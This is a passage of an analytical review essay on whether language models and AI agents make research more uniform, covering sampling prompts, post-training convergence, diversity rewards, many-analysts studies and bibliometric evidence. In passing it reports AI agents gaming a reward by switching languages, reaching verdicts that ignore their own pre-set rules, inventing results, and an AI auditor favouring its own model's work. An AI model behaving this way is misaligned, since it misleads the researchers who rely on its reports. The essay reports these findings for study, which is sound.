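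It is less clear how strong the bias is in practice. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, and with β at 0.05 the lower estimate gives a γ above 12. But these estimates appear to use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If so, α for a 100-token answer would be a hundred times smaller and γ only about 1.1, which has roughly the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.9. So there is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but much less evidence that this preference alone explains how rigid finished models are.

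Sharpening also doesn't by itself make different companies' models alike. If one base model suggested carbonates slightly more often and another suggested ethers slightly more often, strong sharpening would make their suggestions differ more. Their suggestions would become more alike only if both base models already suggested the same thing most often.

### Recovering variety with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. They reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list.

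The tested models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The diversity scores below are averages across models, and a score of 100 would mean the answers had no semantic similarity.

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | A list of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and the method recovered an estimated 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Quality fell slightly with the basic version of the prompt, but less for larger models. Quality rose when larger models reasoned before listing their answers.

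More than half of the gain on every task came from asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for probabilities as well added little or nothing. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to questions with many correct ones, a plain request for all the answers covered 89.8% of them, compared with 84.3% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the two prompts did about equally well.

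A model that repeats itself can often supply alternatives when asked, so post-training seems to hide much of the model's variety without destroying it. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* describes another way to recover that variety, in which a program chooses whether the base model or the post-trained model writes each token. A laboratory could use either method immediately.

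### OLMo and Tulu, stage by stage

After he and Potts compared base and finished models, Peter West co-wrote *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026). The paper argues that models learn sameness in pretraining and that post-training only reveals or magnifies it.

The experiment covered two families of open models at each stage of post-training: OLMo 3, which has its own base models, and Tulu 3, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. It used the same 100 open-ended requests and sampling settings as Jiang and colleagues, with 50 answers to each request. The table gives the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request. The finished models were also trained on tasks with checkable solutions.

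| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference optimisation | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues stress that similarity scores are already high after instruction tuning. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ. By that rough standard, most of the OLMo models' excess similarity was present after instruction tuning, but very little of the Tulu models' was, and they became much more repetitive during preference optimisation. The stage at which answers become more uniform may therefore depend on how the developer trains the model.

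The requests that produced the most similar answers after instruction tuning also did so after later stages of training, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the later stages make answers more similar without changing which requests produce the most similar ones. Part of the correlation may arise because some requests, such as one for a sentence that ends in the word "apple", allow less variety than others.

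The comparison leaves out the base models, which don't reliably answer requests, so it can't show how much sameness instruction tuning added. Fortier and colleagues tried to find out in two other ways.

### Planting metaphors

For the first test, they instruction-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that Claude had written. The metaphors taught the model the format but avoided the topics and images under study. They then drew 100 metaphors each for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. One image was clearly the most common for every topic except hope. The model usually called time a river and nostalgia a photograph, although no example had taught it to, so these associations presumably came from pretraining.

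In further runs, the training examples included one added metaphor for each topic. Its share rose to between 48% and 92% when it was the image the model already used most often, but reached only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common.

Fortier and colleagues also trained the model on food metaphors, which it had never used for these topics. One example began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". After going through its examples fourteen times, the model never called time a sandwich and still called it a river in 48% of its answers. It didn't adopt any of the other food metaphors either. These runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters, but the food metaphors also failed when the researchers repeated the test and adjusted the whole model.

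Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. But in their follow-up test, the model did learn the implausible metaphor about time when they put five to seven copies of it into the training set, less than 1% of the examples. They consider a single copy the more relevant test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their tuning data. That is a good reason to think that most convergence starts elsewhere, but it doesn't show that tuning can't create it. Companies use far larger sets of examples, which could easily repeat a popular idea more than seven times.

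Even with the failed food metaphors, the favourite image's average share across the five topics fell from 39% to 32%. The fall may be partly chance, since each average rests on one training run, but it suggests that a few odd examples can weaken a model's habits even if the model doesn't copy them. Fortier and colleagues did not test tuning data that was more varied throughout.

### Base models and clichés

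For the second test, they asked three base models from different developers to complete metaphors. Given a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the models wrote varied and sometimes messy completions, comparing time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, so that the text looked like an assistant's reply, made the answers much more uniform without any further training. The table shows each model's most common image and the share of answers that used it.

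| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

For doubt and language, all three models already had the same favourite before any post-training. This is some of the most direct evidence that post-training is not the only source of similarity between companies' models.

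It is less clear that these preferences come from human writing. Recent pretraining collections may include text from earlier chatbots, so a prompt containing "Sure! Happy to help." could lead a base model to imitate those chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data included more chatbot text. If so, some of the sameness in base models may come from the post-training of older models.

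Another version of the test partly avoids this problem because its prompt doesn't resemble a chatbot's reply. When three well-worn metaphors preceded the opening, Llama called time a river in 82% of its answers. After three less conventional ones, it did so in 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different images. A good predictor should behave like this, since a reader who has just seen three clichés would also expect a fourth. The base model can write both predictable and unusual metaphors, depending on the text before it.

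So post-training may make a model more likely to give the predictable answer, by settling it into the role of an assistant, and it can also change which answer that is. Llama's most common metaphor for language was a bridge in the base model but a map after the small instruction-tuning run. OLMo's base model usually called time a thief, but all twelve sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from the post-trained OLMo and Tulu models call it a river. These samples are weak evidence, because there is only one per model and stage and the request was worded differently, but they raise the possibility that post-training makes models converge even when their most common answers differed before.

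### Rewarding variety

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed post-training to reward diversity as well as quality. In their method, DARLING, the model writes eight answers to each request, and a second model classifies which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. Its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity, and training makes answers more likely when their reward is above the average for the eight.

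Suppose six of eight electrolyte proposals are the same carbonate with a quality of 0.9, one is a ceramic with 0.8, and one is nonsense with 0.1. If only quality counts, the average score is 0.79. Training favours proposals that score above average, so it strongly favours the carbonate and barely favours the ceramic. DARLING multiplies each proposal's quality by the fraction of the other proposals it differs from. Each carbonate differs from two of the seven others, so it scores 0.9 × 2/7 = 0.26. The ceramic and the nonsense differ from all seven, so they keep their 0.8 and 0.1. The average is then 0.31, and only the ceramic is above it. Because quality and difference are multiplied, the model gets little reward for nonsense that is merely unusual.

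Li and colleagues started from finished Llama models. The table gives the results for the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters.

| | Before | Quality reward only | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers per request | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Win rate on general requests | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| Win rate on creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.8% |
| Win rate on hard prompts | 6.4% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

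Training for quality alone removed more than half of the variety, but DARLING preserved it. With the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26. When asked four times for one shop that sells leather wallets, that model had recommended Amazon all four times. After training, it recommended Bellroy twice, and Fossil and Coach once each.

The only loss of quality in the table is on hard prompts, and it is small enough to be chance. But Li and colleagues also removed a step that rescales the rewards within each group of answers, and much of the gain in quality over ordinary training came from that. Without any reward for diversity, this change raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on general requests and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing, while the number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28. The reward for diversity therefore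 clearly preserved variety, but it improved quality less than the table suggests. GPT-4o picked the winners, so the win rates don't show whether people would agree.

In competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers, rewarding variety helped a small Qwen model find solutions. After training with DARLING, the model solved 61.0% of the problems at least once in up to 128 attempts, compared with 53.4% after ordinary training. Its success rate on a single attempt also rose, from 23.4% to 26.9%. But when Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the model earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its single-attempt success rate fell slightly.

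### Data and objectives are also choices

Fortier and colleagues suggest that convergence may arise naturally from the objectives of language-model training. Their experiments can't establish this, because they didn't vary the pretraining objective or data. Learning to predict text also doesn't require a model to favour the most common answer. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues report that an image's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict whether models converge on it. This counts against the simplest version of the common-record explanation, in which models repeat whatever appears most often in their training text.

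If the sameness does begin in pretraining, the remedy that Singer and Garzino Demo propose becomes more expensive. Hiring new raters for an old base model might not produce a substantially different model, so a company might have to pretrain on different text or with a different objective. But developers choose the text and the objective too, so an origin in pretraining would not show that all AI must make research more uniform. The remedy also doesn't have to come at the stage where the problem began, since DARLING restored variety in finished models.

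However, Li and colleagues rewarded diversity only among a single model's answers, so two companies that used DARLING might still get models with the same range of ideas. To make the models differ from each other, developers would have to compare each answer with the other models' answers during training.

These experiments used metaphors, summaries, games and everyday requests, and none of them tracked how research hypotheses change through the stages of training. Researchers could do this with OLMo, because its base model and intermediate versions are available. They could give each version the papers from the hypothesis hivemind experiment and see when the proposals begin to converge, though they would need to take some care in prompting the base model.

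## AI agents that analyse the same data

Research agents analyse data for a given question in many different ways, even though this is a narrower task than proposing a hypothesis. Researchers measure this variation with many-analysts studies, a design first used to study people. Independent teams receive the same dataset and hypothesis, each analyses the data as it thinks best, and the organisers compare their choices and results. Because the data are identical, any disagreement must come from the analysts.

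In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not.

AI agents are usually compared with the human analysts in a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues. In that study, 73 teams used an international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau's team recorded the analysts' choices in detail, but Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng note in *ForkSCOPE* (2026) that about 95% of the variation in results remained unexplained.

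### Twenty runs each of Claude Code and Codex

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Meysam Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration task to two coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs, read the output and decide what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code used the model Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex used GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times, with no memory of its earlier runs. Both had the same instructions, which were to write a plan before analysing anything, cover six survey questions about what the government should provide, and finish with a verdict on the hypothesis.

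Alizadeh and colleagues picked 20 of the 73 human teams at random for comparison. In the table, an estimate is clearly negative or positive if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The similarity of two analyses is the number of choices they share, divided by the number that at least one of them makes. For example, if one analysis includes France and Spain, another includes France and Italy, and both control for age, they share two of four choices and score 0.5.

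| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Clearly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Clearly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Median similarity of two analyses | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Largest set of identical analyses | 3 | 18 | 17 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it. That is true of the number of estimates, but two Codex analyses typically had much more in common than two human ones. Claude Code's analyses were about as similar to each other as the human ones, although Claude Code produced three times as many. Many of the agents' duplicates came from repeated checks on one preferred analysis, while human duplicates came from separate teams that happened to make the same choices.

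Claude Code's estimates did not differ detectably from those of the human teams on four of the six survey questions, and Codex's did not on three of those four. The samples were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected. If AI always made research more uniform, one would expect each agent to settle on a single standard analysis, but neither did.

### What the two agents have in common

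Analysts could also combine the six survey questions into one overall score for support for social policy. This score was the only outcome on which both agents clearly differed from the human teams, and both differed in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the score from a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams drew on different theories of which questions belong together. About 24% of the human analyses used a statistical model to work out how the questions relate to an underlying attitude, but none of the agents' analyses did, according to the automatic coding.

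The agents also chose from a narrower range of countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with two of the 20 Claude Code runs and one of the 20 Codex runs. This may be partly because the instructions told the agents to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies. The instructions less easily explain why all 40 of the agents' plans compared alternative sources of immigration data, which no human plan did.

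Claude Code's analyses tended to resemble those of Codex, another company's agent, more than they resembled each other (the median similarity between the two agents' analyses was 0.55). The median similarity between Claude Code's analyses and the human teams' was only 0.38. On this measure, adding the human teams' analyses to Claude Code's would have increased variety more than adding Codex's.

These similarity scores are rough, however. The human codes come from Breznau's dataset, but Alizadeh and colleagues coded the agents' choices with an automatic search for certain text patterns in each run's files. The results sometimes conflict with what they found by reading the files. For example, the search coded about 61% of Claude Code's analyses as supporting the hypothesis, but by their own reading only two of its 20 runs did. If the search also missed differences between analyses within a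 run, the agents' work was more varied than the scores suggest.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

Variety of method is a problem if the analyst can choose the conclusion after seeing the results. A typical Claude Code run produced about 53 estimates, of which about ten were clearly negative. An analyst could cite those ten to support a claim that immigration reduces support for social policy, even though most of the estimates show no clear effect. Analysts can guard against this by setting a rule in advance, such as accepting the hypothesis only if at least four of the six survey questions give a clearly negative result.

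Alizadeh and colleagues tested this discipline by running each agent another 20 times with instructions to try other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, normal | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, normal | Codex, told to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly negative estimates | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

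The share of Claude Code's verdicts that expressed support went from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed little. Someone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing rules. Under the normal instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for the verdict, compared with eight when it was told to select. In that second condition, 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, including at least ten of the 12 without a rule and at least six of the eight with one. None of the 11 runs with a rule had supported it under the normal instructions, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Only two of the 20 conclusions in the second condition quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the normal instructions, which suggests that Claude Code also stopped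 applying the rules it had written.

Claude Code did roughly what the instruction asked, and nobody gave the human teams the same instruction, so the experiment does not show that Claude Code is more biased than a person would be. Human teams' conclusions can also fail to match their estimates. In Breznau's study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

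### How the model and the persona change conclusions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a broader test, with 4,946 runs of two Claude models and two models from the Chinese Qwen family. The agents analysed the referee data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and an American survey about television news and political views. The researchers fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate, so disagreements could not come from agents measuring different things.

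They also gave each agent one of five personas. One was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The other two were told to search for the analysis that most strongly supported it, and one of these was told to do so by any means. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher for the most aggressive searcher than for the doubter, by 34 percentage points on the television news data and 66 points on the programming data. Believing or doubting the hypothesis made only a modest difference by itself. The choice of model also mattered, especially for the referee and programming data, where models with the same persona often reached different conclusions.

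An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected more than half of the runs by the two searching personas. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, and it rejected its own runs less often than those of the others. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or it may be lenient towards work that resembles its own.

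Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief stated in the instructions could be enough to change an agent's conclusion. They used the immigration data and three other datasets, which covered coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They gave each agent (Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6) one of two opposing beliefs and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, saw the results of each round before planning the next, and reported one of the 100 analyses.

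On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as they responded to their results. An agent with anti-immigration views took a negative result as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views took an almost identical result as a sign that it should account for differences between countries. A gap of 0.008 appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real relationship.

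Poor statistical work doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 78% of a sample of 40. These reviewers saw only a summary of the analysis the agent chose, not the 99 alternatives.

This seems to contradict *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, where a stated anti-immigration belief barely changed either agent's average estimates. Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Alizadeh and colleagues made the agents commit to a plan before seeing any results, then averaged all the estimates. Miao and colleagues let the agents adapt and used only the one result each agent chose to report. Their experiment also compared opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. But the agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* were also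 free to adapt, and belief alone had little effect there, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

### A map of 4,392 analyses

Miao and colleagues also kept the analyses that agents tried but did not report. They combined 60 runs on the immigration data, a third of them by agents with no stated belief. Of the 4,392 analyses without major errors, 71% gave a negative estimate and most of the rest gave a positive one. The estimate depended a lot on how an analysis measured immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to find a negative effect, while those that used the number arriving tended to find a positive one.

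Their proposal is to compare a published result with this collection. If *t* is the published result, its m-value is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*, share with a result ≥ *t*)

For example, if only 2% of the agents' analyses give a result at least as high as a human researcher's, that result has an m-value of 0.04. If human researchers had in effect picked analyses at random from the same collection, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, which Miao and colleagues interpret as a sign of selective reporting.

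A low m-value could also be a sign of originality. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, so a researcher with an unusual but sensible method could get a low m-value only because agents don't use it. A journal that treated low m-values with suspicion would push researchers towards the analyses that AI agents usually produce.

The collection also comes from a single model. Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with Codex and found that the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the choice of agent hardly matters, because a collection that never gave a value below 0.05 would have agreed with the original on 86.5% of them.

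### Choices that a fixed list misses

Most of these comparisons depend on a list of the choices an analyst can make. Alizadeh and colleagues based their list on what Breznau's human teams had done, so it can miss both new differences and new similarities among agents. For example, 90% of Claude Code's plans included a check that repeats the analysis leaving out one country at a time, which no human plan mentioned.

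Balaji and colleagues examined how much such lists leave out. Bertran and colleagues had used 21 categories to sort the choices in 207 runs on the referee data, but 33% of the 1,120 extracted choices fit none of the categories. Balaji and colleagues instead built categories from the analysts' code. A language model identified each decision in the code, grouped decisions that had the same effect, and treated two options as alternatives if a competent analyst could not use both in one analysis. People then reviewed the uncertain cases.

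Seventeen decisions each came up for at least a quarter of the analysts and substantially divided them. The one most closely associated with the verdict was how to calculate the standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is. Readers would often miss such decisions, because the agents' written reports revealed only about 64% of the decisions in their code, and human reports revealed about 53%. These figures cover only one dataset, one AI model and 19 human teams that had shared their code.

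### Why analyses vary more than hypotheses

Large differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to clash with the finding that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses. A model asked for one hypothesis has to choose a question, and it can give the most typical answer. In the immigration task, the question is given, and textbooks and earlier studies describe many accepted ways to answer it. The agents also had to cover six outcomes and two measures of immigration and plan checks on their results, so even a minimal design contained about a dozen estimates. Similarly, asking a chatbot for a list of jokes instead of one reveals variety that a single answer hides.

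Forty laboratories could therefore use an agent to analyse their electrolyte data in hundreds of ways and still all test the same carbonate. A many-analysts study can't detect this narrowing in what laboratories study, because its organisers choose the question. It can only show that agents don't have to make the analysis of a given question uniform. That finding supports Singer and Garzino Demo's view that sameness is avoidable, although much of the variety came from repeated runs of one model rather than from different models.

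Repeated runs are also a poor substitute for independent teams. Suppose that the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* runs is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent analyses. If ρ is 0.3, twenty runs are worth about three independent analyses, and a thousand runs are still worth only 3.3. The spread of the estimates doesn't reveal ρ, because an error that all the runs share moves every estimate by the same amount. Human teams share errors too, and Breznau's teams had all begun by replicating the same earlier study. But they did not all have the same training.

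The agents may also have known the human study. It had been public for years when Alizadeh and colleagues ran their test, so it could have been in the training data. The agents could also have found it online, because they had unrestricted web search and only an instruction not to consult earlier results. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some agents recalled the published findings on referees instead of analysing the data. None of Claude Code's or Codex's analyses exactly matched one from the 20 human teams, which is some evidence against direct copying, but an agent could still have borrowed from the teams' range of methods. Memory is less likely to explain the variety in the programming trial, because the trial was probably too recent to be in the models' training data and Bertran and colleagues had reversed its original hypothesis.

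## What the record of published science shows

Unlike many-analysts studies, published papers can show whether AI changes which questions scientists ask. The largest study of such papers is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the analysis of 41.3 million papers that James Evans co-wrote. It found that scientists who use AI have more successful careers, but their papers collectively cover a narrower range of topics than other papers.

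### Forty-one million papers

Hao and colleagues studied papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers mostly develop AI methods instead of applying them. They trained a small language model to recognise which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Compared with the choices of human experts, the model's choices had an F1-score of 0.875 out of 1, a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total.

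To measure breadth, they used an embedding model to place each paper on a 768-dimensional map of science, based on its title and abstract. They drew 1,000 AI papers from a discipline, calculated the average position *c*, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

knowledge extent = the largest distance ‖pᵢ − c‖ for any paper *i* in the sample

They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers that didn't use AI. The table compares the two groups.

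| Measure | AI research compared with other research |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a junior researcher first leads a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Knowledge extent | 4.63% smaller |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less |

Knowledge extent was smaller for AI papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. The advantages for individuals remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. But they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect. A well-equipped laboratory, for example, might both publish more and be more likely to try AI.

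### What the 4.63% measures

According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but the figure compares AI papers with other papers from the same discipline and doesn't measure change over time. Adding a narrow group of papers to a field doesn't remove the papers already there, so the field narrows only if scientists write AI papers instead of more varied ones. The comparison doesn't test whether they do. AI papers make up 0.75% of the record, so only about 1.5% of randomly drawn pairs of papers include one, and their direct effect on the record's average variety must be small. That effect could become larger, because their share is growing quickly.

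Some of the difference may also come from how the map works. The embedding model was trained using citations and places papers by the wording of their titles and abstracts. AI papers share terms such as "neural network" and often cite the same work on methods, which could place them closer together even if their topics are as varied as those of other papers. Comparing them with papers that use another common technique, such as mass spectrometry, would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

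Knowledge extent can also rise when papers bunch together. Suppose 1,000 papers are about two electrolytes that are 1 unit apart on the map. If 500 papers study each, the average position is halfway between them and the extent is 0.5. If 999 study one and a single paper studies the other, the extent is 0.999. The measure therefore nearly doubles when the field almost abandons one of its two topics. Hao and colleagues also calculated an entropy, which does fall when papers bunch together, and it was lower for AI papers too. That makes the finding of concentration more convincing than the 4.63% would be alone.

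The 22% figure is harder to interpret. Engagement here measures how often papers that cite the same study also cite each other. For example, ten papers that cite the same electrolyte study form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, their engagement is 20%. Hao and colleagues found less engagement among papers that cite AI work, which they call "lonely crowds" because the papers gather around a popular result without building on each other. They also found that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are 76.51% closer than the closest pairs that do, which suggests that some teams unknowingly duplicate each other's work. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest pair in a larger set tends to be closer just by chance.

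A more favourable interpretation is that a new AI method might spread to several fields whose researchers have little reason to cite each other. Engagement would then be low even though nobody's interests had narrowed. Consistent with this, an AI paper and the papers that cite it cover 3.46% more ground, on average, than a non-AI paper and the papers that cite it.

### Narrower research before chatbots

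Hao and colleagues divide their data into periods of traditional machine learning (1980 to 2014), deep learning (2015 to 2022) and generative AI (from 2023). The most common methods across all three periods include support vector machines, principal component analysis and convolutional neural networks. These are general techniques that laboratories apply to their own data, so their users don't all receive suggestions from the same model. Large language models are also among the common methods. Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the generative period preliminary, but its results agree with those for earlier periods.

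A single dominant language model therefore can't be the main cause of this pattern. The study also provides little evidence about chatbots as advisers, because if a chemist asks ChatGPT for ten hypotheses and doesn't mention AI in the abstract of the resulting paper, the paper counts as non-AI research.

The availability of data is a more likely explanation. Hao and colleagues examined why some topics attract more AI research than others. A topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. Support vector machines and neural networks are very different, but both need many examples to learn from. Laboratories using either can easily study the conductivity of liquids, for which there are plenty of measurements. Neither method helps much with batteries that fail after three winters if hardly anyone has recorded such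 failures. Messeri and Crockett warned about this monoculture of knowing, which can arise with many different tools.

Using a variety of tools doesn't prevent narrowing if they all need the same kind of data. This is a problem for Singer and Garzino Demo's diagnosis, but less of a problem for their claim that narrowing is avoidable. Hao and colleagues think AI should help scientists collect new kinds of data instead of only analysing what they already have, and developers could choose to build systems that do this. A laboratory wouldn't get this benefit just by adding a second chatbot.

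Science may also have been narrowing for reasons unrelated to AI. Evans reported in 2008 that electronic publication was narrowing scholarship. *More of the same?* (2026) cites this alongside evidence that large fields tend to keep to familiar directions. So any narrowing since AI arrived has to be compared with what was already happening.

### More papers in more similar words

Several studies cover the years since ChatGPT, but most of them measure how scientists write rather than what they study. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After scientists started drafting with language models, they produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written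 with language models it was a sign of a worse one. Forty laboratories that write faster might publish more papers on carbonates or use the saved time to try ceramics, and a count of papers wouldn't show which.

The wording of papers seems to have become more alike in some ways. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study in which the diversity of writing styles fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, in scientific journals as well as in local news and on social media. *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025) compared 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 and found that AI-assisted articles from countries where English is not the main language increasingly resembled the writing of authors in the United States. The effect was strongest for teams from a single country whose language is very different from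 English. For these authors, more uniform prose may remove an unfair disadvantage, and it doesn't require them to change their research questions.

A rise in similarity after 2022 is also not necessarily due to chatbots. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) analysed 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. From 2009 to 2020, an average of 0.39% of distinct four-word phrases appeared in at least two papers. The share was between 0.42% and 0.45% every year from 2021 to 2025, but the rise began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT. In 2026, when AI use should have been most widespread, the share fell back to 0.39%. Boilerplate can also distort such counts. The phrases that CHI papers shared most in 2020 came from a copyright notice that was in most of the sampled papers that year but in only 6% the year before.

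The growth of science creates another false sign of uniformity. Suppose each earlier electrolyte paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a passage similar to one in a new paper. With 500 earlier papers, the chance of at least one match is 39%, and with 2,000 it is 86%, although no author has become less original. *More of the same?* avoids this problem by comparing every paper with the same number of earlier ones, in a sample of more than 26,000 full texts from eight fields.

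*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) compared computer science abstracts with their nearest neighbours on a map like the one Hao and colleagues used. By September 2024, language models had modified an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the half of abstracts closest to another abstract, and 18.7% in the other half. Language models may have made these abstracts more alike, or researchers in crowded fields, where many teams study the same topic, may use language models more.

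In a student thesis, Raccuglia compared more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that writing styles had changed, but that vocabulary and overall meaning had not become significantly more uniform. This is weak evidence that research topics have stayed varied, since two years may be too short for new tools to change what laboratories study and publish.

### AlphaFold, one tool for a whole field

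Structural biology is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a whole field relies on one AI tool. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost more than $100,000. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often almost as accurately as an experiment. By 2022, anyone could download predictions for over 200 million proteins. Before that, scientists had solved about 130,000 distinct structures.

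AlphaFold2 learned mainly from structures that scientists had already solved, so it might have drawn them further towards familiar proteins, but it might also have made unfamiliar proteins easier to study. Economists and other researchers have tested these possibilities with much the same public records and reached different answers.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that scientists studied unfamiliar proteins more after AlphaFold2's release than the earlier trend predicted. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had previously solved a closely related protein, allowing a year for work already under way. Before the release, the share of novel structures per project was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated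 among proteins with confident predictions and papers that cited AlphaFold2. The citations are ambiguous evidence, though, because scientists who have already chosen an unfamiliar protein have more need of a prediction.

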